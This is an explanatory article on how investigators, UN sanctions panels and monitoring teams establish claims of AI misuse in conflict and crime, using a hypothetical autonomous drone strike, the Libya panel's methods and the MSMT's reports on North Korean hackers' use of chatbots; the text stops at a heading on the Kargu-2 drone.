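# Evidentiary standards for documenting AI misuse in conflict and crime

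## What a claim of AI misuse has to prove

Evidentiary standards are the rules for judging when a claim has enough evidence to count as a finding. AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause or assist harm, whether or not the system worked as designed. No single body sets the standards for proving it. UN investigators, criminal courts, intelligence agencies, AI companies, journalists and the maintainers of incident databases all publish claims that somebody used AI to pick targets, break into networks, fake a recording or plan a crime. They use different standards, and some never state theirs. Accounts of the same episode in a court judgment, a company's blog and a newspaper may therefore rest on very different degrees of proof.

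Most of these claims are also several claims at once. Take an invented case. In a civil war, a small drone dives into a pickup truck on a road outside a town and kills three men. Two days later a local news site reports that an "AI drone" from the army's northern brigade hunted the men down with no human in control, and that they would be alive without it. Anyone who wanted to prove that would have to establish five things:

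1. **The event.** A drone did hit the truck on that road, and three men died.
2. **AI involvement.** The drone carried software that could recognise or choose targets.
3. **What the AI did.** That software picked the truck and started the dive, with nobody steering from a screen.
4. **Who used it.** The northern brigade launched the drone, and meant to use it that way.
5. **What difference it made.** Without the AI the harm would have been different: no strike, say, or other victims.

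These are the claim elements, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Lawyers already make a similar distinction. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, separates "crime-based evidence", which shows that a crime took place, from "linkage evidence", which ties a responsible person to it. The first and fourth elements fit that scheme fairly well. The second and third are newer, because with a conventional weapon such as a rifle there is seldom any question of whether the weapon itself chose the target.

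The fifth element is the one people skip. If a pilot would have flown the same drone into the same truck, the AI changed how the men died and perhaps who is to blame, but it didn't add three deaths. Suppose, though, that the army's enemies were jamming radio signals along that road. A remotely piloted drone that depended on a radio link might never have reached the truck, and the case that the AI made a difference gets much stronger. (Incident databases apply a causation test of their own.)

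### Why the AI part is hard to see

The word "autonomous" is difficult to apply even before anyone looks at evidence. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how armed forces work with robots, there is no universally accepted definition or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and most of the literature treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The most-cited definition, from a 2023 US Defense Department directive, covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) similarly covers weapons that "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input", but also includes a place to specify the level of autonomy. Both definitions describe what a weapon can do, while the news site's claim concerns what one drone did on one afternoon,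 and a drone that fits either definition may still have had a pilot that day.

Older arms control could rely on physical differences between weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Their warheads differed, and trained experts can check physical measurements against an objective standard. The paper finds no comparable method for identifying harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens.

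Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a drone that people otherwise fly by remote control. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, writes that armed forces would hardly let outside inspectors read their control software, and if they did, they could load a different version soon afterwards. Identifying the model of drone that hit the truck might therefore establish the second element, but it can't establish the third.

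Wreckage can sometimes indicate whether a drone acted autonomously. Kallenborn reasons that a drone with no apparent means of receiving remote input probably acted by itself, while one without a chip designed for AI work probably could not have. If a drone has both a receiver and an AI chip, its hardware is compatible with control by a pilot, with a pilot whose software takes over the steering in the last seconds, and with full autonomy.

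The behaviour that witnesses see can suggest that AI controlled an attack, but it doesn't prove it. Kallenborn and Altmann both suggest looking for very fast reactions, or for more drones than any plausible number of operators could handle. But drones on pre-set GPS routes can also arrive in a coordinated mass. When Ukraine sent about a hundred drones against airfields across Russia at the start of June 2025, an observer might well have assumed that a machine was running the attack. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) notes that individual pilots reportedly flew them, one per drone.

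Records are usually the best evidence, and they usually belong to the accused. Armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, according to Altmann. If a person flew the drone in the invented case, the brigade probably has the video that person watched and a log of the command to attack. Publishing them would largely answer the charge that the drone acted autonomously, but it would also show the brigade killing three men and might reveal to its enemies something about how it fights. The brigade therefore has reasons to keep quiet whether or not a person flew the drone, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

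Altmann has a proposal for getting round this under a future treaty. It works roughly as follows:

- The weapon and its control station each store a full record of every attack in a "black box" that stays in national hands.
- Software computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if a single bit of the record changes and from which nobody can reconstruct the original.
- The weapon also stores the control station's code, with a time stamp earlier than its own, which shows that a link between the two existed when the attack took place.
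- A treaty organisation collects only the codes. Months later it can ask for a full record, compute the hash again and see whether the two match.

The technology exists. Altmann thinks political will is the main obstacle, and the scheme would still need testing against cheats.

Even a detailed, unaltered log can't prove that the sensor data was true, as the Lieber Institute article argues. It can show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to a target and how long each step took. But if an enemy feeds a group of drones slightly false data for weeks, the records still look orderly.

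The article also complicates the question of who used the system. In some groups of drones, each one attacks only when its own targeting threshold is met, and people confirm the targets on the record. In others, a lead drone coordinates and the rest follow. Engineers and commanders choose the arrangement long before the flight. If a follower drone hit the truck, investigators may need to look for whoever set the lead drone's parameters, and that person may never have served in the northern brigade.

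All of this also applies beyond weapons. A phishing email written by a chatbot can read like one written by a person, and the company that runs the chatbot holds the record of the conversation.

### How sure a body has to be

A standard of proof is how sure a body must be before it states something as a finding. Four standards matter here, from weakest to strongest. The UN examples come from OHCHR's 2015 guidance for commissions of inquiry, which collects the wordings earlier missions used.

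| Standard | What it asks | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Reliable material, consistent with other verified facts, tends to show that something happened or that a person took part | UN inquiries on Darfur (2004) and Timor-Leste (2006), for identifying perpetrators; the UN mapping of crimes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2008), for incidents |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe it | UN commissions on Syria (2011–2014) and North Korea (2013) |
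| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | UN inquiries on the Gaza aid flotilla (2010) and Libya (2011); civil courts in common-law countries |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal courts |

Commissions of inquiry mostly use lower standards of proof, partly for practical reasons. They don't convict anyone, so they don't need a criminal standard. Most human rights investigators also have no power to compel witnesses or search buildings, and OHCHR accepts that the choice of standard may depend on what information a mission can get. Criminal courts require a higher standard because a wrong finding can put somebody in prison; OHCHR's protocol ties this standard and the stricter rules of evidence to the rights of the accused. Aksenova and Bergsmo, writing on fact-finding in international criminal law, say the purpose of trials is to establish individual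 responsibility, while fact-finding missions serve whatever objectives their mandates give them. The standard also varies within the International Criminal Court, whose judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" before they issue an arrest warrant and proof beyond reasonable doubt before they convict.

The labels for standards of proof are less precise than a table suggests. OHCHR classifies the flotilla mission as using the balance of probabilities, yet its members wrote that they "felt sure of their conclusions", which sounds like much more than 51% confidence. The Gaza mission of 2009 asked for "sufficient information of a credible and reliable nature" and did not elaborate. Practice varied enough that the Geneva Academy's *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding*, a research project that reported in 2014, surveyed UN missions, regional bodies and non-governmental organisations. OHCHR advises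 commissions to name their standard and explain it in the report.

For AI claims that advice doesn't go quite far enough, because a reader also needs to know which element the standard covers. The Darfur commission applied suspicion to the question of who did it, and the Congo mapping applied it to whether an incident happened at all. A UN report could have solid grounds to believe that a drone killed the three men, and very little for its next sentence, which adds that nobody was flying it. (The disputed UN account of a drone attack in Libya raises this question.)

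### Five elements at 90%

Suppose an investigator gets every element of the drone claim to 90%. Most people would be happy with that. If the elements are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. The full claim scrapes past the balance of probabilities and comes nowhere near a criminal standard. To hold the whole thing at 90%, the investigator would need each element at about 98%.

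The 59% figure treats the five elements as independent, which is a simplification. If the software chose the truck, then the drone had software, so proving the third element also proves the second. Five statements that are each 90% likely can all be true with any probability from 50% to 90%, depending on how much the ways of being wrong overlap. The 59% figure is correct without independence if each 90% is the probability of that element given that the earlier ones are true.

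In real cases, some parts of a claim are better supported than others. For the invented strike, plausible figures might be 99% that it happened, 90% that the drone had AI on board, 40% that the AI chose the target, 80% that the brigade was responsible, and 50% that the AI made the claimed difference, with each figure assuming the earlier parts are true. The probability that all five are true is then about 14%, while the probability that the first two are true is 89%. A careful reporter can therefore write that a drone with target-recognition software killed three men, but not yet that the AI chose to target them.

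### Three sources, or one source three times

Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source that did not get its information from the first. OHCHR tells investigators to aim for two additional independent and reliable sources for any piece of information, but accepts one additional source if the original is reliable and first-hand. The investigator's own observations can count as corroboration, such as seeing scars that match an account of torture.

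Some arithmetic shows why independence carries so much of the weight. Say that before any reports come in, the chance that the drone picked its own target is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Say also that each source makes the evidence four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. A witness who would give this account in 60% of true cases and 15% of false ones is a source of that strength. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then says to multiply the odds by four for each independent source:

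| Independent sources | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Suppose that three news outlets carry the story, but the second and third copied it from the first. The copies would exist whether or not the drone was autonomous, so they add no evidence of autonomy, and the probability stays at about 31%. This is called circular reporting, where several reports look independent but rest on one original source. OHCHR's protocol lists it among the hazards of online material. In practice, partial copying can also mislead. The second outlet may have phoned the hospital and confirmed three deaths, which corroborates the event, but copied the claim about autonomy from the first.

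Sources can also be independent of each other and still provide no evidence on the point at issue. Ten villagers' separate accounts of hearing the explosion make the strike nearly certain but barely change the odds that a pilot was watching.

Investigators should also justify the starting figure. If only one drone strike in a hundred in this war were autonomous, the same three independent sources would raise the probability of the claim to about 39%. Two people who start from 10% and 1% can agree on how much weight to give each source and still disagree about the conclusion.

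### Where an item came from, and what it proves

Much of the evidence will be digital files. For example, a video might show an officer of the northern brigade standing beside a drone and boasting that it "thinks for itself".

A file's provenance is where it came from and what has happened to it since. Investigators can rarely trace it all the way back, because a clip may have passed through private messaging groups before anyone posted it publicly. In its protocol, OHCHR therefore prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online". The chain of custody begins once an investigator has the file, and records everyone who held it, when, and what they did to it. A hash made at collection lets others check later that the file has not changed. Neither the hash nor the chain of custody can show whether the file was faked before it was collected.

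Authentication means showing that an item is what it is said to be. The protocol treats this as separate from checking the content. In its example, investigators authenticate a video of a person making statements, then verify the statements. If the officer's video is authentic, it proves that he said the drone thinks for itself, but he may have been repeating a sales brochure.

The last term, confidence level, broadly means any stated degree of certainty attached to a finding, in words or as a percentage. US intelligence analysts use it in a narrower sense that is worth borrowing. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts a seven-step scale for likelihood. On that scale, the 31% from the copied reports is "unlikely" (20–45%), the 59% for five good elements is "likely" (55–80%)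 and the 88% from three independent sources is "very likely" (80–95%). Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on how well the analyst understands the subject. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

They may still confuse likelihood with confidence. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, years of revised guidance have failed to define a confidence level clearly or to show that it gives readers an accurate sense of the uncertainty. The distinction is still of some use in the drone case. An analyst could write that a drone almost certainly killed the three men, and that the software is unlikely to have chosen them. In a separate sentence, the analyst would state low confidence in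 the second judgment, because it rests on one witness and a model number, and add that the brigade's own video could overturn it.

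## How UN sanctions panels gather and test evidence

A sanctions panel is a small group of independent experts whom the UN Secretary-General appoints to monitor compliance with Security Council sanctions. The Libya panel dates from 2011, and a panel on North Korea worked from 2009 to 2024. Members are usually specialists in arms, finance, shipping or the region. They answer to a committee of all fifteen Council members. The committee can put a person on a sanctions list, which obliges every state to freeze that person's assets. The panel can only recommend a listing.

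UN sanctions panels can't subpoena witnesses or documents, so they request information by letter, and recipients may not reply. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) records that the contact person for the Libyan National Army, one of the main armed factions, answered none of the panel's correspondence. The panel's rules allow it to tell the sanctions committee when someone withholds information, but it can apply little pressure beyond that.

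A panel's findings can still start a criminal case. In August 2026, the head of Libya's Presidential Council sent panel reports on oil smuggling to the country's chief prosecutor, according to Xinhua's *Libya's Presidential Council refers UN reports on illegal oil exports to prosecutor* (2026). He asked for a judicial investigation of the contracts, quantities and revenues the panel had described, so the prosecutor was to treat the reports as leads and establish the facts again.

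### The 2006 guidelines

Panels take their methods from a report that a Security Council working group on sanctions wrote in 2006, usually cited by its document number, S/2006/997. Its advice on evidence comes down to this:

- Rely on verified, genuine documents, on concrete evidence and on what the experts themselves observe on site, with photographs where possible.
- Identify sources. Where naming a source would put somebody at risk, protect the identity and handle the material confidentially.
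- Corroborate information with sources that are independent of each other.
- Explain the methods in the report, and put the "hard" evidence in annexes where readers can examine it.
- Show the accused party the allegation and invite a reply before publication.
- Publish rebuttals and corrections that arrive later.

These practices are not binding. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the UN Security Council unanimously took note of them "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note of them too. Still, a panel that ignored them would be easy for any government it had accused to criticize.

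The guidelines suit evidence about crates, ships and bank transfers. An expert can photograph a missile's serial number, and readers can see the photograph. In the hypothetical drone strike on the pickup truck, the same approach would probably establish that the strike happened and might identify the model of drone. It would help much less in determining whether software chose the truck, because an expert can't observe that at the wreck.

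### How the Libya panel applied them

The Libya panel wrote that it had kept to "the highest achievable standard of proof" despite pandemic travel restrictions. The word "achievable" makes this a promise about effort, and the highest achievable standard may not be very high in a year when experts can hardly travel. The report also leaves some doubt about the panel's travel. Its main text describes a visit to Libya in late November 2020, but the annex on humanitarian law investigations says the panel was "prevented from visiting Libya", perhaps because nobody updated the annex.

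According to its annexes on method, the panel requires at least three kinds of source from a list of ten to document explosive-weapon attacks on civilians. The list includes two eyewitnesses or victims, an organisation that investigated independently, death certificates if fewer than ten people were hurt or killed, satellite images, and technical evidence such as craters and recovered fragments. Images of the damage must come from at least two unrelated sources. Social media posts don't count as evidence until several independent or technical sources corroborate them.

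Suppose the three men in the pickup truck were civilians. Two villagers who saw the drone dive, three death certificates and two sets of photographs of the fragments would satisfy the rule, and the panel could justifiably report that a drone killed the men. But none of this evidence would show whether anybody was steering the drone, so a sentence about autonomy in the same paragraph would seem better supported than it was.

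The panel accepted officials' public statements as factual unless it established contrary facts. This rule is sensible for admissions, since a minister who confirms that his army bombed a depot has little reason to invent it. But it could make findings about AI unreliable. A general who announces on television that his new drones choose their own targets may be advertising them or trying to frighten the other side, and the panel would report his claim as fact unless it established otherwise.

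The panel also required five of its six members to agree before it adopted any text or conclusion, and all six before it recommended sanctions on anyone. Agreement among experts adds no evidence, but it makes it harder for one member to include a theory that only they favor.

#### The right to answer

The panel acknowledged that simply being named in a report can harm someone, so it made offering an "opportunity to reply" the norm. It could skip this step if a warning would endanger sources or panel members, cut off access to vital sources, gravely harm humanitarian access or let the person move assets, or for any other reason it could justify. It offered the opportunity in "the majority of incidents", so some accused parties did not get one.

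The right to respond is narrower for violations of humanitarian law. Once the panel has finished investigating, it asks those responsible for a response "in so far as it relates to the attribution of responsibility". On a strict reading, the panel would tell the northern brigade that it held the brigade responsible for the strike, but might never mention the claim that the brigade's drone acted alone, which is the claim the brigade could best answer from its own records.

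A specific reply can change a panel's finding. In December 2020 news media reported on a leaked document, apparently from Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, saying that 1,200 RSF fighters had arrived at an air base in Libya. The RSF's spokesman called the document a forgery and presented evidence. The panel discounted the media reports. It printed the document beside a genuine one and listed the differences: the eagle in the insignia was black instead of yellow, the paper was yellow instead of white, there were more than nine watermarks instead of one, and the issuing department did not exist.

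However, the panel had separately established, from confidential sources with detailed knowledge, that the RSF sent about 700 fighters to the same area in 2019. Anyone who relied on the forged document alone would have believed its false account before the reply, then wrongly cleared the RSF afterwards.

Witnesses' public denials can be unreliable because the witnesses may have been offered money to make them. The panel investigated Black Shield, a security company in the United Arab Emirates that recruited 611 Sudanese men as civilian guards and flew 276 of them to Libya without telling them where they were going. The evidence was good by the 2006 guidelines: sample contracts, visas, interviews with recruits, satellite images of the camps and a video that one man had secretly filmed during training. After the men's families protested, people who identified themselves as company representatives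 offered $3,000 to each man who had been sent to Libya if he would deny the press reports on live video. The recruits' representatives refused. If they had accepted, an investigator working from public video would have found many first-hand witnesses falsely denying the reports.

#### Two standards of proof in one paragraph

The methods annex gives two very different standards for how sure the panel must be about violations of humanitarian law and human rights. The first requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that the incident happened as described and, based on several corroborating sources, that the identified perpetrator was responsible. The next sentence gives the standard as "beyond a reasonable doubt". At the International Criminal Court, "reasonable grounds to believe" is the threshold for an arrest warrant, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

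Perhaps the panel meant the lower standard for the incident and the higher one for the culprit. It didn't write that, and a reader can't tell which test a given sentence in the report has passed. Neither standard mentions the capabilities of a weapon. (The same report contains the much-quoted passage on the Kargu-2 drone.)

It is unclear whether the Libya panel holds people "responsible" on reasonable grounds or beyond reasonable doubt, and the difference matters to anyone facing an asset freeze. *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (Lester, 2026) summarises the panel's 2026 report, which covers October 2024 to February 2026. The panel found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye in breach of the arms embargo and held three named people personally responsible for violations. It recommended that the committee consider sanctions against those who had broken the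 embargo or supported illicit oil networks.

### A clearer standard in Sudan

Unlike a sanctions panel, the UN's fact-finding mission on Sudan reports to the Human Rights Council and does not monitor sanctions, although in September 2026 it urged extending the Darfur arms embargo to the whole country. That month it also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that both the Sudanese army and the RSF had used drones to commit serious violations of humanitarian law, some of them war crimes, according to allAfrica's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Finds Drone Warfare and External Networks...* (2026). Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026) reports that foreign weapons and technology had helped both sides strike civilian areas far from the front.

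The mission's standard is lower than the stricter of the Libya panel's two, but the reader knows what it is. allAfrica's *UN Human Rights Council Urged to Widen Sudan Arms Embargo* (2026) reports that Sudan's government rejected any attempt to treat the warring parties as equivalent and blamed outside support for the RSF for prolonging the war. The government's objection to equivalence doesn't address whether a particular drone hit a particular market.

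The drone finding covers what happened and who did it, but not whether AI was involved. It doesn't need to, since an attack on civilians can be a war crime whether a pilot or a computer flew the drone over the last hundred metres. Modern drones often carry AI, but recording the attack as AI misuse for that reason would add a claim that the mission has not established to its standard of proof.

### After the North Korea panel

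Between 2010 and 2024 the North Korea panel published 20 reports. By early 2024 it was investigating arms shipments from North Korea to Russia, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The following month three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv. According to press accounts, they identified it as a North Korean missile from the Hwasong-11 series. The inspection was a model of on-site observation. The experts submitted their findings to the committee rather than publishing them, so the public learned of them through the press.

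In October 2024, eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team is not a UN body, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it. It is made up of governments rather than independent experts, and it publishes largely what those governments know.

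MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), repeatedly uses the phrase "according to an MSMT participating state", usually without naming the state. One such state put North Korea's deliveries at up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition between January and mid-December 2024. The report then gives an estimate by the Open Source Centre, a research group, of 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The second figure is lower even though it covers a longer period. It counts fewer types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap. The team was right to print both figures, but it didn't try to reconcile them.

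On other points the governments' information held up well. A participating state reported that more than 11,000 North Korean soldiers had gone to Russia in late 2024, and in April 2025 North Korea publicly acknowledged sending troops. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines weapons in the field, took apart missile remains in Ukraine and independently concluded that they were North Korean. So it would be wrong to dismiss a claim simply because it comes from an intelligence service. But readers can't tell which claims are sound until an admission or wreckage confirms them, and AI use rarely leaves physical evidence of this kind.

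### What the monitoring team wrote about AI

The MSMT's second report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), covers hacking and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names. (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation.) It draws on information from governments, companies and open sources. The team wrote that it had checked the content against multiple sources and had "high confidence" in it.

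AI comes up in several places, and the sources vary widely in quality. The table uses researchers' names for two North Korean hacking groups, CryptoCore and TraderTraitor.

| The team's statement | Source it gave | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for remote jobs create fake identities with generative AI tools such as ChatGPT | Palo Alto Networks, a security company, in November 2023 | The company's public post |
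| Chatbots help hackers write more authentic phishing messages and develop malware | "Participating States and other sources", with no footnote of its own | Nothing |
| Hackers, some linked to CryptoCore, used OpenAI's tools to debug code and to research hacking tools and cryptocurrency | OpenAI's threat report of February 2025 | The company's report, though not the chat logs behind it |
| CryptoCore and TraderTraitor obtained ChatGPT accounts, and TraderTraitor acquired accounts for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI tool, in 2025 | An unnamed participating state | Nothing |
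| IT workers put AI-generated faces on their profiles | An unnamed company | That the two face-generating websites named by the team exist |

These statements differ in what they prove as well as in who vouches for them. The unnamed state's claim about accounts, if correct, shows that two groups of hackers could use a chatbot. That is fairly weak evidence of AI involvement, the second claim element, because people open accounts for many reasons. It does not show what the hackers typed or whether the answers were useful. OpenAI's statement goes further by describing tasks.

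The evidence on the fake job applicants has a different gap. Some of their files became public by accident on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to a participating state, these included résumés with false identities, scripts for introducing oneself and sample answers to interview questions. The files are good evidence of fraud, but as the team describes them, they don't show that AI was involved, because a person could have written them without it. For evidence of AI use, a reader has to rely on the security company.

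The fifth element, what difference the AI made, barely appears. "More authentic" phishing messages suggests an improvement, and the team gave no figure for how many more people fell for them. The best illustration is the biggest theft in the report. In February 2025 TraderTraitor stole nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The team describes the break-in step by step:

1. The hackers sent phishing emails to a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers.
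2. They probably posed as recruiters and got him to run malicious code disguised as a test for a job.
3. From his computer they took credentials for the company's cloud account.
4. They altered the approval screen, so that Bybit's staff thought they were signing a routine internal transfer when they were handing over control of the funds.

That account does not mention AI. Ten pages later, the team writes that the same group obtained ChatGPT accounts, and DeepSeek accounts in the same year as the theft. A chatbot may have polished the phishing emails, but the report contains no evidence that one did, so an incident record that combined the two passages to say North Korea used AI to steal $1.5 billion would be unsupported.

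#### What "high confidence" covers

The team gave one confidence level for a report of well over a hundred pages, which can't be right for every sentence in it. US intelligence analysts attach confidence levels to particular judgments for this reason. The team showed it can be more precise when it estimated that at least $1.19 billion was stolen in 2024. That figure includes only thefts that governments could attribute to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty", and the team warned that the true total may be higher. It gave no such threshold for its statements about AI.

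A reader also cannot tell whether the multiple sources were independent. The government that told the team about ChatGPT accounts may have learned of them from an intercept, a seized laptop or OpenAI itself. If it was OpenAI, the government's information and the company's public report are one source on AI use, and counting them as two is circular reporting. The team thanked six companies by name, but its footnotes on the AI-generated faces cite only "a private sector partner". There may be a good commercial reason for withholding the name, but it leaves outsiders unable to ask the company how it knew.

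(US prosecutors have charged people who helped the IT workers, and those cases put some of the same conduct in front of a court.)

#### North Korea's answer

North Korea's UN mission called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) an illegal body and its cyber findings a fabrication, according to *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. In September 2026, after the team published a further report on labourers abroad, Pyongyang called it a US-backed "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference, according to Hou (2026), *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*. A month later, Pyongyang dismissed a joint statement by the team's eleven member states and the European Union as a "strategic failure", according to Yonhap (2026), *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions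 as 'strategic failure'*.

The complaint about legal status has some force, because the Security Council did not create this body and people sometimes wrongly call its reports "UN findings". But the team's legal status does not affect whether a hacker opened a DeepSeek account. North Korea's blanket denial is weak evidence, because it would issue one whether the findings were true or false. The RSF's answer to the forged document was more useful because it gave the panel details to check.

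#### An outside critique

In *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, 38 North, a publication specialising in North Korea, called the cyber report one of the most detailed assessments of its kind and did not dispute its sourcing, but criticised its analysis. It said the team treated IT workers as an extension of the hacking units, when many of them may simply be earning wages for the state. It also found that the report gave many examples of money laundering without showing how the money moves overall, and that governments with few analysts would struggle to act on those examples.

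Its first point applies to claims about AI. One group of North Koreans may use synthetic faces to get a programming job, and another may use a chatbot to debug malware. Combining the two into the claim "North Korean hackers use deepfakes and chatbots" gets the fourth element, who used the AI, wrong for at least part of the evidence.

The line between North Korean IT workers and hackers can be blurred. In March 2024, someone the team considers a probable North Korean IT worker stole about $62.5 million from Munchables, a cryptocurrency game, couldn't launder the money and returned it the next day. 38 North sees this as a sign that the thief had the skills of a programmer, far from those of a trained cyber unit.

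### How much politics, and how much secrecy

Russia's veto is the clearest case of political pressure on a panel, because a permanent member of the Council shut down a body that had started to investigate it. Milder pressure is built into the procedure, because governments see the reports before anyone else does. *Letter dated 6 December 2024 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2024) records that the committee received that year's report on 12 November and considered it on 5 December. Those dates don't show that any government had the text changed, but a government with something to hide had three weeks' notice. Drafts also leak. At the end of March 2026, the Libyan outlet Alwasat quoted the panel's unpublished text in *5+5 Joint Military Commission Lacks the Authority and Influence* (2026). An accused party can therefore see the accusation in the news while still preparing a reply.

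Moving the work outside the UN removes the veto, but the governments that supply the monitoring team's evidence also decide what to publish and impose sanctions of their own. Alongside the cyber report, the MSMT states called for efforts to hold violators accountable, "including through sanctions". Yonhap reported that in October 2026 they cited the team's findings in a statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions on North Korea. This doesn't make the findings false, but it leaves no participant with much incentive to publish evidence against them.

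The Libya panel handled unnamed sources better than the monitoring team does. It put sensitive evidence in secure UN archives, could pass source details to the Council in confidential annexes, and offered the committee further images and documents on request. The public still couldn't see the material, but people outside the panel could, including diplomats from states that disliked the conclusions. The monitoring team's footnote "MSMT Participating State information" gives readers no comparable way to check the evidence. Intelligence services would object, sometimes correctly, that any detail may expose a source.

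Short mandates also harm investigations, because experts may leave just as a case matures. The Council first created the Libya panel for one year, and panels have to be renewed repeatedly. Panels cope by carrying investigations over from one report to the next. The Libya panel had reported the presence of the RSF in Libya in 2019, and its next report put the deployment at about 700 fighters, who stayed until mid-September of that year and saw no combat. A claim about AI may need to be carried over in the same way if it depends on a laboratory taking apart a circuit board or a company agreeing to search its logs. A panel that must report in a few months is likely to publish the claims in the manufacturer's brochure about what the drone can do.

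The monitoring team (MSMT) improved its process for *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) by sending advance notice to 35 countries and printing replies that contained new, substantive information. The statement of sources in its 2025 cyber report mentions no such step.

On the same page of the 2026 report, however, the team concedes that it can't independently verify all the media reports it cites. It still writes that their content "corroborates the MSMT's understanding" of the labour programme and so supports high confidence. This reasoning would worry an evidence lawyer because corroboration ought to test a belief. If investigators select articles that fit what they already think, their confidence will rise whether or not the original belief was sound.

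Member states that reviewed UN sanctions in the 2010s suggested that panels get support from specialised investigators, such as those at the international criminal tribunals. They also suggested that panels discuss cases with the governments concerned while a report is still in draft, and they wanted a permanent UN unit to collect good practice from one panel and pass it to the next. Specialists would help most with AI, since a panel of six that already has to cover arms, oil, finance and human rights will rarely include anyone who can analyse a drone's software.

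An easier change would be for footnotes to state what kind of evidence a government has. The government can disclose this without revealing its name or source. The evidence might be an intercepted message, a seized device, a tip from a company, or an analyst's inference from the style of a phishing email. Each would support a different statement about AI, but the footnotes for all four could currently read the same.

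## Weapon debris and the claim of an autonomous attack in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack on people concerns the Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020. The claim comes from the UN's Libya panel, which has extensive experience identifying weapons from debris, but the panel cites no debris in its sentence about autonomy.

### What fragments can show

In April 2019 missiles hit the southern suburbs of Tripoli while forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were fighting to take the city from the UN-recognised government. Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report* says the panel's experts examined photographs of the debris and identified a Blue Arrow, a Chinese air-to-surface missile that was new to Libya. Only three countries had it in service, and the experts raised the possible involvement of one of them, the United Arab Emirates.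 They were right to call this only possible, because identifying the missile and the countries that had it does not show whose crew launched it.

Debris can occasionally show how people controlled a weapon. In January 2020 a missile killed about 30 cadets at Tripoli's military academy. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reprinted a report by engineers from the government's defence ministry, who had collected fragments and identified a Blue Arrow 7 with laser guidance. A missile of that kind follows a laser spot that somebody, normally the drone's crew, holds on the target. A person therefore almost certainly picked the academy. Investigators can draw that conclusion from metal because the missile has only one way of finding its target. (The engineers were less careful with the casualties. They wrote that 32 students had died and then listed 26, while the health ministry counted 30.)

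In other cases the evidence isn't enough even to identify the weapon. Explosions killed 17 civilians in and around their homes at Qasr Bin Ghashir in June 2020. The panel had images that "unquestionably" showed heavy attacks on the area, but the resolution was too low to determine the type or origin of the ordnance.

Tracing a weapon back along its supply route takes more than the fragment. These examples come from the panel's tables of embargo violations:

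| What the panel identified | What it could conclude | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| A Serbian 120 mm mortar bomb | The manufacturer confirmed that it had supplied the United Arab Emirates | Who fired it |
| A Pantsir S-1 air defence system on a KaMAZ truck | It was not one of the Emirati systems already in Libya; the panel held Russia responsible | Little about its origin |
| Russian rifle cartridges from a lot made in November 2019 | Somebody brought them to Libya during the embargo | Who bought them from the factory |
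| Bulgarian mortar bombs with two lot numbers | The country of manufacture | Which state, if any, sent them |
| A Warmate loitering munition | The model | Both the supplier and the user |

The mortar bomb from Serbia is the only one of these items that the panel linked to a buyer through a manufacturer's reply. The panel asked another company about armoured vehicles that closely resembled its products. The company denied making them and offered no other explanation, and the panel listed no responsible state. The panel also warned that the country where a weapon was made isn't necessarily involved in a violation.

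### Two sentences about the Kargu-2

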